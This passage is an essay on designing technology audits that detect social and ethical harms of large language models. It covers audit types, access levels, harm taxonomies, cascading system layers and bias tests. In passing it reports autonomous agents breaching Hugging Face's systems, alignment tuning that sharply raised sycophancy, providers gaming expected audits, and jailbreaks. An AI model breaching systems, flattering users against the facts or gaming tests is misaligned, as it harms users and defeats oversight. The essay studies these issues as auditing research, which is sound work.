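# Designing technology audits to detect social and ethical harms of large language models

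## What a technology audit is and why language models are hard to audit

A technology audit is an independent examination of an AI system's properties or effects. The auditor sends the system questions and studies the answers, or inspects its data, components or weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output). The auditor then reports the findings to people who can act on them. Academics, journalists, regulators and hired firms conduct audits, often to find out whether a system treats some people worse than others. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. Auditors have found them hard to examine with their existing methods.

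Writers on AI use the word "audit" in several ways. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines it broadly, as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it and communicating the result. The entity can be a company or a program. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, uses the word more narrowly to mean probing a system from the outside, typically without its owner's consent. Unlike a tax auditor, an AI auditor usually cannot oblige a company to hand over its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures a system, such as running a benchmark, and reserves "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination that gives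 outsiders assurance.

### Kinds of audit

A governance audit examines the organisation that builds or deploys a system, including its procedures, responsibilities and risk management. The auditor interviews staff, reads documents and walks through processes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates this as the cheapest kind of audit, with the longest-lasting findings, because companies seldom change who decides what. It also warns that such an audit can become detached from technical reality. A company with an excellent written procedure for bias testing may still sell a biased product. A technology audit can detect that bias, but it will not explain why nobody fixed it. Mökander and colleagues therefore want both kinds of audit, in a scheme that covers the company, the model and the application. They think existing governance methods work for the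 makers of language models, but that technology audits need significant changes.

Auditors also differ in whom they answer to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Many other writers call everyone outside the company external. Internal auditors see more but have an employer to please, while outsiders often see little. When autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that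 OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

An audit before deployment can prevent harm, but the auditor has to guess how people will use the system. After deployment, the auditor can study real use, but some of the damage has already happened. These later audits are either snapshot audits, done once or at set dates, or continuous audits, which involve ongoing measurement.

Finally, an auditor may check a system against a fixed standard or look more broadly for risks. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the system with a rule, such as a legal limit on how far a hiring tool's selection rates may differ between groups. In a risk audit, the auditor asks how the system works and what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone would give too little assurance for language models, partly because standards had yet to emerge and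 partly because rules written for one sector fit badly with a model used in many. Some rules have been introduced since, but the mismatch with sector-specific rules remains.

### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual vocabulary for levels of audit access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights, and lets the auditor train it further to see what emerges. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and the company's own test results. Some writers count this last kind as part of white-box access.

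Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should get. They argue that it lets the auditor attribute what they observe to the system itself, protects the company's trade secrets, and allows the same test to be used after the company changes how it trains the model. They concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues are more critical of black-box access. They argue that a language model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thought of. A developer who knows the test can also patch the answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

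Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying how much of the target each could see, how many queries it could send and how large it was. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, but access was decisive in catching a developer who had substituted a false answer. In a third test, on lies told by four large language models, most of the improvement came from the first small amount of access to the model's internal activity. The fairness result bears most closely on social harms, but it comes from 1,650 small classifiers with five input features each. The gap between groups is a single number, and it is an open question whether the result carries over to a chatbot that writes paragraphs.

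### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Black-box auditing grew out of a method for detecting human discrimination. Metaxa traces the method to social scientists in the 1960s who checked whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to housing studies by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. In the best-known version, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent CVs under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and count the replies. Because the researchers assign the names at random, a consistent difference in replies points to the name as the cause. The results are often simple percentages, which makes them suitable for use in court.

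The classic early case involving a computer is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Travel agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, so American arranged for its own flights to appear first, even when they were longer and more expensive. Rival airlines compiled data on the pattern. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that preferential display was the whole point of building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria.

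Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the CV method to internet platforms and described five designs. An auditor can read the code, but companies guard it, and even experts disagreed in public about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code did. An auditor can ask users what they saw, which doesn't interfere with the platform but makes causes hard to establish. In a scraping audit, a script sends a platform repeated requests and records the results. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users with different characteristics. In the fifth design, the auditor hires people or recruits volunteers to do what the sock puppets would do. Sandvig and colleagues preferred this design, largely because US computer crime law made automated querying risky. They also insisted that only a pattern across many trials counts as evidence, since a platform may show one person a particular result for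 any number of reasons.

Researchers applied these ideas mainly to social media and search engines, where they studied personalisation and price discrimination (Urman et al., 2024). In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that Google was 25% more likely to show advertisements suggesting an arrest record next to Black-sounding names than next to white-sounding ones (described in Penn HCI teaching slides). The system she audited had one known function, choosing an advertisement, so she could vary the name, count the outcomes and compare them.

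### From base model to application

A chatbot doesn't have such a simple structure. For example, a customer might ask a bank's customer service chatbot to refund an overdraft fee.

The chatbot starts as a base model, which a developer trains to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of web pages and books. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the customer's question, it might well produce three more, as if continuing a consumer forum page. The developer then trains it further on example conversations and human ratings of its answers until it behaves like an assistant. The provider offers this final version, the served model, to other companies, usually through an API, an interface that lets software send prompts and receive answers.

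The bank builds its application around the served model. Its engineers write a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every customer's message. The prompt might restrict the chatbot to banking matters and allow one fee refund a year. The engineers also add a search tool that fetches the bank's policies, a memory of earlier conversations, a filter that blocks risky answers and a router that passes some customers to human staff. These middle layers alter what goes into the model or what comes out, but the customer sees only the chat interface.

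An auditor who queries the served model through the API is therefore testing something the bank's customers never encounter, while one who types into the chat window is testing the whole system without knowing which part produced the answer. Published research can confuse these layers because many papers use "base model" to mean the served model, usually to contrast it with a product built on top. If the researchers got their answers from a commercial chat API, the model had almost certainly received the further training, so their results are weak evidence about the base model in the strict sense.

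### Why one prompt gives different answers

*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) explains that a language model produces a probability distribution, which software samples from to generate text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one, and the model recalculates with that token included. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

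A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose the bank's chatbot has written "We", and at temperature 1 the next word is "can" with probability 60%, "cannot" with 30% and "may" with 10%. These probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "can" approaches 100%.

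Comparing one answer to Emily with one answer to Lakisha can therefore mislead an auditor. Even if the model treats the two names identically, at temperature 1 there is a 48% chance that exactly one of the answers reads "We can" by luck. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness but may also hide a real difference. If the probability of "can" is 90% for Emily and 60% for Lakisha, both answers read "We can" at temperature zero. The auditor then reports equal treatment, even though customers of a chatbot running at temperature 1 would not get it.

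### The harms an audit looks for

The most widely used taxonomy of language model risks comes from researchers at DeepMind. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks in six areas, and the 2022 paper revised some of the names.

| Risk area | An example |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | GPT-3, a model from 2020, likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. |
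| Information hazards | The chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. |
| Misinformation harms | A chatbot gives a pregnant woman the wrong account of her state's abortion law. |
| Malicious uses | A fraudster uses a model to write thousands of personalised scam messages. |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A customer takes a friendly chatbot for something like a person and confides too much. |
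| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Automation leaves call-centre workers with fewer or worse jobs. |

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many such lists, used these six areas as its starting framework. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 200 studies and instead sorted harms largely by when they arise, from gathering training data to use in schools and hospitals. It includes the low pay of the people who label training data, which Weidinger and colleagues had set aside.

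Technology audits detect some of these harms better than others. They can measure misinformation where someone can establish the right answer. Metaxa's group compiled the abortion law of every US state and put thousands of questions to chatbots. Penn Engineering reports that the answers were about 78% accurate on average, but only 44% accurate for North Dakota. But querying a model cannot show how many call-centre workers lost their jobs. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) repeats earlier researchers' point that some societal impacts cannot be audited.

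The first area includes two kinds of harm, which auditors measure differently. Harms of allocation occur when a system leads to an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, such as jobs or refunds of overdraft fees. Harms of representation occur when a system portrays a group badly, for example by demeaning or stereotyping it. An auditor can often count allocations, but portrayals are harder to measure because some stereotypes appear only across many sentences. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that uses passive verbs more often with women's names than with men's, though no single sentence is objectionable.

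### Four properties that strain the older methods

Sweeney's study worked because the system had one purpose. The model behind the bank's chatbot may also tutor children and summarise medical notes. An auditor who finds that it treats customers equally over bank fees learns very little about how it marks essays. Auditors who begin by asking what a system is for, as in many older audits, have no obvious place to start. Until someone defines a product, it is hard even to identify which communities the model might affect.

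A second difficulty is that a language model's outputs vary. Earlier auditors also needed many trials, because platforms personalise their results, but they usually recorded something discrete, such as an advertisement or a price. A chatbot may grant two customers the same refund but reply warmly to one and lecture the other on budgeting, and it may word both replies differently the next time. The auditor has to decide what counts as a difference before testing whether it is larger than chance would produce.

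An auditor with only black-box access also cannot study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system, as Casper and colleagues point out. If the bank's chatbot refuses refunds more often to customers who write in imperfect English, the cause might be the served model, the system prompt, the policy search or the router. Two companies control those parts, and Diakopoulos notes that an auditor may need access from both.

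Any result the auditor obtains can go out of date when the system changes without notice. Platforms changed their algorithms in earlier years too. Google, for example, stopped placing its own health pages first after a researcher publicised the practice. More parties can change a chatbot, and they can do so more often. The provider may update the model while the bank rewrites its system prompt, and neither has to tell the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. The bank's auditor would therefore need to record which model and system prompt were running on the day of the test, but an outside auditor often has no way to find out.

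## The case for auditing at several levels

A bank's chatbot may treat customers badly because of the text its provider trained the model on, because of something the bank's engineers added, or because neither company gave anyone the job of checking it. Mökander and colleagues argue that no single audit can find all these faults. They propose three: a governance audit of the company that develops the model, a model audit before anyone adapts the model to a particular use, and an application audit of products that run on it.

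They base the plan on seven claims:

1. Audits that check only compliance are unlikely to give enough assurance.
2. The auditors have to come from outside the company.
3. Auditors and providers need to collaborate actively.
4. Auditing must cover both the organisation and the technology.
5. The methods of technology audits need "significant modifications".
6. Audits of the model itself will play a key role in finding its limitations and telling others about them.
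7. Some auditing has to continue after release.

Mökander and colleagues based their plan for three coordinated audits on a review of 126 documents and refined it through more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, AI developers and policymakers. They did not test it on a real model, so they have no measurements showing that three audits catch more harm than one.

### Why technology audits need to change

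Earlier auditors could examine a system's purpose or its effects. In a functionality audit, the auditor asks what the system is for and whether that purpose is sound. In an impact audit, the auditor studies how the system affects people and the environment, regardless of its purpose. Both work well for a program that looks for fractures in X-rays, because its purpose is clear and an auditor can count the fractures it misses and compare the count across groups of patients.

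Before a language model is released, an auditor has no single intended use to check it against and cannot measure its effects, because most of the people it will affect have yet to encounter it. Waiting until a product is built on the model solves these problems only for that product. Mökander and colleagues add that larger models have shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, so tests of an earlier model are a poor guide to a later one, and that some systems keep learning from new data after release.

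The proposed solution keeps both older kinds of audit but applies them to the application, which, unlike the model, has a purpose and users. It adds a separate audit of the model before release and continuous monitoring of the application afterwards.

### Auditing the model

The model audit takes place after initial training and before adaptation. Mökander and colleagues count training on human ratings as adaptation, so their model audit, read strictly, covers the base model. The plan does not make clear which level should cover the model served to users. This matters because only experiments can show whether a base model's faults carry over into products.

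The auditor first decides which of the model's characteristics to measure. Mökander and colleagues set three criteria. The characteristic should be socially and ethically relevant, meaning that it links directly to a known risk. It should be predictably transferable, meaning that it affects the products people later build on the model. The auditor must also be able to measure it with existing tools. A tendency to reveal personal data from the training text meets all three criteria, but unjust discrimination does not, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and on local law.

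An auditor can examine intrinsic properties, such as whether the training data are complete and consistent, without considering any particular use, but this is often expensive and technically difficult for large datasets. Alternatively, the auditor can test the model on many possible uses, link the results to general characteristics and combine them using weights. Mökander and colleagues think testing across uses may work better for assessing performance, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a model handles 90% of banking questions acceptably, 80% of homework questions and 50% of requests to summarise medical notes. With equal weights, it scores 73%. If banking makes up 80% of its traffic, homework 15% and medicine 5%, weighting by traffic gives 86.5%, and the medical failures barely affect the score.

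Mökander and colleagues illustrate the model audit with four characteristics. The first is performance, which auditors measure with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. One early benchmark, GLUE, combined several language tasks into a single score. Models soon matched non-expert humans on such tests, and the scores then revealed little about how the models differed. Mökander and colleagues therefore recommend using many benchmarks.

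Robustness is how well a model handles unexpected input. An auditor can alter test questions to try to make the model fail, or compare its performance across groups of people. The group comparison comes closest to a test for discrimination. For example, an auditor could check whether a model interprets customers' messages less accurately when they write in imperfect English.

Information security concerns how easily someone could extract training data from the model. An auditor can use a measure called exposure to test whether the model has memorised a rare sequence. Suppose the training data contain a random six-digit account code. The auditor ranks all one million possible codes by the probability the model assigns them, and calculates log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank of the true code). If the true code comes first, its exposure is about 20, which suggests that the model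 has memorised it. If it comes halfway down the list, its exposure is 1, about what chance would produce. This test requires access to both the model and its training data.

Truthfulness is the hardest of the four to define. The benchmark TruthfulQA gives a model a percentage score on 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a model with a high score may still be wrong about a specialised subject, such as a bank's refund rules. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge a general problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They answer that courts settle disputes about truth every day without first resolving the philosophical questions, and that auditors can also use imperfect working definitions. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends a later version of the plan to systems that produce images and sound,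 and lists the other three characteristics as examples but not truthfulness.

### Auditing the application

In an application audit, the auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical. If it isn't, the product should not go on the market, however well the model performs. The auditor then uses the provider's list of permitted uses and the results of the model audit to check whether the underlying model suits the product. For instance, if the model audit found frequent arithmetic errors, the bank should not let the chatbot calculate overdraft charges unaided.

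The auditor next assesses the product's impact. Before release, the auditor can test the product in a sandbox, an environment that imitates real conditions, and work through scenarios of what might go wrong. After release, the auditor reviews outputs periodically or uses a program that monitors them continuously and raises an alarm when they cross a set limit. The bank's auditor might set that limit at a difference of five percentage points between the refund rates of two groups of customers. Interviews with customers can reveal harms that such figures don't show.

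Mökander and colleagues assign discrimination mainly to the application level because the same words can be acceptable in one setting and insulting in another. They note that training a model to avoid "toxic" language can suppress text written by or about marginalised groups. They think application auditors usually need only black-box access. They would require governance and model audits of every provider but use application audits more selectively.

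The plan depends on sharing results between levels. The model auditor's report goes to the application auditor, whose records of real harms go back to the provider to inform the model's redesign. The governance auditor checks that the provider has a process for acting on these records. Without this check, the bank's auditor could find a fault in the model that the provider never corrects.

### Would auditing applications be enough?

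Some critics would skip the model and audit only applications, since harm depends on context. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for the importance of context in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, using the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to lure them to a malicious web page. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The model writes it without access to the web page, so the only way to make the model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

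However, the essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to bias, and that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. They also accept that some outputs, such as memorised copyrighted text, are a problem in any context. The essay therefore gives limited support to an applications-only approach to social harms.

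Safety engineering offers reasons to audit both individual products and the model they share. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that a car part is difficult to analyse separately from the car. An electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and considering every possible arrangement is harder than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, which is a reason to doubt any general verdict on its safety. But safety engineers also worry about common cause failures, in which one underlying fault makes several parts fail together, as can happen with products that share a model.

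Audits of single applications are poorly suited to detecting whether the same people are rejected everywhere. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites research showing that when decision-makers share a model, the people one of them rejects tend to be rejected by all. Suppose ten employers use screening tools that each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is about one in ten million. If they share a model and make exactly the same errors, the chance is 20%. An auditor who examines only one employer's tool will find a 20% error rate in both cases.

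Mökander and colleagues reply that auditors don't have to choose between auditing models and auditing applications. Some faults arise before a model is built into an application, for example from how a provider gathers training data, and providers should take precautions against risks they can reasonably foresee. They point to commercial systems that identified gender from photographs less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved the systems after researchers published the results. Mökander and colleagues conclude that the companies had managed the risk badly, since they were evidently able to fix the fault.

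This reply supports governance audits more directly than model audits, and Mökander and colleagues do recommend governance audits at this point in the paper. They support model audits for a different reason, that the companies building products need to know a model's limitations. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives another reason. An auditor who examines the safeguards around a model can find out whether they would detect a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's restrictions, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting.

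The applications-only position is therefore weak where many products share the same fault. But Mökander and colleagues accept that the objection limits what an auditor can conclude about discrimination from examining a model. An auditor who finds bias in the training data cannot tell from that alone whether the bank will treat its customers unfairly.

### The missing middle layers

In April 2025 Neumann and Singh, in *Caught in the Cascade*, argued that auditors who examine the model and the finished product still miss what happens in between. They developed the argument in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), which describes five kinds of transformation that the components around a model can make:

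- Augmentative transformations add information or abilities, as when a search tool fetches the bank's refund policy.
- Behavioural transformations change how the model processes information. System prompts and further training both do this.
- End-user contextual transformations bring in details about the person, such as earlier conversations or saved preferences.
- Restrictive transformations remove or block material, for example with a safety filter.
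- Presentational transformations change the format of an answer, perhaps by cutting a long explanation to a few bullet points.

These changes accumulate, and some override others. In the "chain of command" that OpenAI publishes for its models, the company's rules take priority over a developer's instructions, which take priority over the user's. The bank might tell its chatbot to do something the provider's rules forbid. The customer would see neither instruction, and each company usually sees only the parts it manages.

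Neumann and Singh illustrate the problem with an imaginary mental health chatbot that an employer provides for its staff. An employee types, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about project deadlines and late nights at work from a database and passes them to an outside service that predicts whether someone is having a mental health crisis. The service returns a positive result. The employer's server receives a crisis plan and sends it, with the background material, to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply suited to someone in crisis. By the end, the system has escalated a passing complaint about stress to a high-priority case and filed a formal report.

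Each component worked as intended, in that the database found relevant messages, the prediction service responded to signs of strain, and the model followed the plan it received. Neumann and Singh say that a model audit would show whether the model can recognise distress, while an application audit would show the help it finally offered. Neither audit would explain how one sentence led to a formal report. They add in a footnote that escalation may sometimes be the right outcome. To call this case a harm, an auditor would need an independent judgement of whether the employee was in danger, perhaps from clinicians who read the same messages.

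This hypothetical example shows more about the difficulty of finding a harm's cause than about the difficulty of detecting the harm. An application auditor who created test users with realistic message histories could well notice too many reports, but one who used only new accounts would probably miss the effect, because those accounts would have no late-night messages to retrieve. Neumann and Singh accept that application audits may detect such effects, but say that these audits often cannot identify the cause.

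Testing the components one at a time could also give false reassurance. Suppose the chatbot escalates the employee's sentence 2% of the time when both its message history and its workplace counselling rules are switched off. Switching on the history alone raises the rate to 5%, and switching on the rules alone raises it to 6%. If the two effects added up, the rate with both switched on would be 9%. If the auditor instead finds a rate of 40%, the other 31 percentage points come from the interaction between the two components. The auditor can only find this interaction by testing the components together, and the number of combinations doubles with each added component, so ten components that can each be on or off give 1,024 configurations.

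An outsider usually cannot switch components on and off, and even an auditor who can may learn little about other products. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that the effects of system prompts vary with the model, the subject and small changes in wording. AI agents make the task harder because they may choose their tools while they work, so the components can change between requests. Neumann and Singh propose research into tracing data as it passes between components, but do not yet offer a tested method. They also warn that publishing safety prompts could help attackers, and suggest disclosing them selectively.

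Their criticism exposes a weakness in the three-level plan. Mökander and colleagues cover the middle layers in principle, because those layers are part of the application. But they usually consider black-box access sufficient at that level, and an auditor with only that access will rarely be able to tell which component needs fixing.

### Working with providers or against their wishes

Greater access usually requires the provider's help. Mökander and colleagues distinguish collaborative audits, in which the provider and the auditor work together to give assurance, from adversarial audits, in which outsiders without special access try to expose harm. They favour collaboration because providers have expertise, resources and the system itself. They support their general claim that collaborative audits are the most effective by citing a 1997 book on auditing, which is weak evidence about language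 models.

Collaboration can also compromise the auditor. Mökander and colleagues warn that private auditors who depend on good relations with providers may collude with them, and discuss four alternatives without choosing one: a government agency, an industry body, a non-profit and an international organisation. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the company under audit pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also calls for collaboration, but describes a serious conflict of interest when one firm is both auditor and consultant.

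Providers do not always cooperate with audits. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which companies repeatedly delayed or never provided access to data they had promised. It also warns that providers can game a test they expect. Adversarial auditors can reduce this risk by not announcing themselves. Goyal and colleagues suggest that more data or computing power may make some important audits possible even when a company refuses access to its model.

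The better approach depends on what the auditor wants to know. An outsider can often establish that a chatbot treats two groups differently, and the result is more credible when the provider doesn't know about the test. But the auditor generally needs the provider's cooperation to find out whether the training data, the system prompt or a filter caused the difference.

Brundage and colleagues describe safeguards for audits that need such cooperation. Auditors would set their own criteria and could change the scope as problems emerged. They would disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had weaker protection because OpenAI could redact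 their report.

### Can a technical audit question a system's purpose?

Even an independent auditor with full access may examine a system without asking whether it should exist. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) raise this objection in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, using the example of an algorithm that US health systems bought to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, but health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. In 2019 researchers reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

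Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an auditor who accepts cost as the target could certify such a system as accurate. They call this "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an audit then makes it look authoritative. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions.

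The health example also shows that a technical audit can call a system's target into question. The researchers found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with separate evidence of how ill the patients were. An auditor with a good measure of the stated goal can show that a system is optimized for something else, but cannot determine from measurements alone whether the goal is good.

Safety engineers have faced a similar problem. McDermid and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system was safe if it worked as intended. As machines became more autonomous, they also began to assess the intended function. Mökander and colleagues also ask whether an application's purpose is legal and ethical, so the objection applies less to their plan than to audits that only compare error rates.

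Even if the workplace chatbot's developers eliminated nearly all the false alarms, staff might still object to their employer receiving reports about their mental health. To assess that objection, an auditor would need to know why the employer bought the system, who reads the reports and whether an employee can have one withdrawn. The auditor would find the answers in contracts, policies and interviews with staff.

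A governance audit of the model's provider would not supply them. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) notes that auditors at that level can examine a company's stated aims but can assess avoidance of harm only indirectly, and that the effect on people's autonomy depends heavily on the final application. The employer would need its own governance audit. Mökander and colleagues considered such audits for companies that build on language models, but left them out because there are so many such companies. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest adding their questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews rather than creating another kind of audit.

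### Where each kind of harm can be seen

The table shows where an auditor is most likely to see each of the six areas of risk. It largely follows Mökander and colleagues, who accept that some harms lie beyond all three levels. They argue, for instance, that job losses from automation call for social and political reform. The last column also takes account of the middle layers.

| Risk area | Where an auditor can best see it | What the auditor may miss there |
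|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Application | Biases in the training data, which a model audit can reveal, and the middle layer responsible |
| Information hazards | Model, for memorised personal data; governance, for how the provider gathered and protected the data | Sensitive facts that an application infers about its users |
| Misinformation harms | Model | Errors on specialised subjects, or in documents that the application retrieves |
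| Malicious uses | Governance, through the provider's rules on access and licensing | Requests that look harmless, such as the text of a phishing email |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Application, especially through interviews with users | Which component encouraged misplaced trust, such as a memory of earlier conversations |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Application, for some environmental effects | Job losses and other changes across the economy |

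## Testing the model beneath the product

The bank's chatbot might treat customers equally in every conversation an auditor tries, while the model beneath it still associates immigrants with unpaid debts. To check for this, an auditor can examine the base model, the text it learned from, or the numbers inside it as it runs. These tests can show where a bias came from and whether further training removed it. Researchers disagree about whether the tests can also predict how the finished product will treat people.

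### Scoring probabilities

A base model only continues text, so it is hard to audit by asking it questions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models early in training often failed to produce a valid answer on a question-answering test, even after five worked examples. Auditors therefore tend to examine the probabilities that the model assigns to different continuations instead of its answers.

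Suppose an auditor gives a base model two openings and records the probability of two possible next words. The numbers here are invented.

| Opening | "careless" | "careful" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The immigrant customer was" | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2 |
| "The local customer was" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5 |

The top row alone proves little, because "careless" might be the more common word in such sentences. Comparing the rows is more informative. Changing "local" to "immigrant" quadruples the odds of "careless" against "careful". An auditor who sampled answers instead would see either word less than once in a hundred answers, and would need several thousand answers to each opening to detect the difference reliably.

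One pair of words could still be a quirk, so auditors use large collections of sentence pairs. Two common ones are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. A typical pair describes Italy as full of "lazy" people in one sentence and "diligent" people in the other. Yahia and colleagues calculate the average preference for the stereotype as

(1/*N*) Σ [log *P*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) − log *P*(*a<sub>i</sub>*)],

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the stereotyped sentence in pair *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* is its opposite, *N* is the number of pairs, and log *P* is the log-probability of the sentence, adjusted for its length. A positive result means that the model favours stereotypes on average. A simpler score counts the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, with 50% as the neutral point.

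Scores for particular kinds of bias can be unstable. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. An auditor who tests only one model could attribute a score to the developer's choices when it resulted from the random seed.

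### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. An auditor who runs the same test on a series of checkpoints can see when a bias appears and how later training affects it.

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, many of them from OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. In the one-billion-parameter version, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level, even through the training that turned the model into an assistant. The researchers conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pre-training. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and a model's preference between two ready-made sentences is only indirect evidence of how it would behave in a conversation with a customer.

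A test based on free writing gave a different result. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations. They tested the base model and then the checkpoint from each of three later training stages, which used example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable solutions. When the prompt left out the worker's gender, the odds that the model would write about a woman rose at every stage, to 2.3, 2.8 and 3.1 times those of the base model. If a base model made half of its workers women, odds 3.1 times as high would mean about 76%. Compared with the US workforce, the models overrepresented women in all but the most male-dominated occupations, although the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

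When the prompt did state the gender, further training made the stories about men more varied in content but had much less effect on the stories about women. An auditor who looked only at the ratio of women to men would have missed this difference.

Comparisons between a base model and an assistant have a built-in weakness, because the two need different prompts. Gadhia and colleagues had to give the base model the opening of a story to continue, but they instructed the later checkpoints to write one. Some of the first increase may therefore come from the change in wording. This doesn't affect the later increases, because those checkpoints all received an instruction.

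Further training can also create a fault that the base model hardly shows. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how often a cue in the prompt leads a model to abandon a correct answer it can otherwise give, for example through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The OLMo 2 base model did this in 5.3% of cases, compared with 57.7% after training on example conversations. An assistant could therefore agree with a customer who wrongly insists that a fee is legal, even though a test of the base model would have given little warning.

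### Searching the training data

An auditor with access to the training text can check whether it already contained a bias. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection used to train the first OLMo models. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

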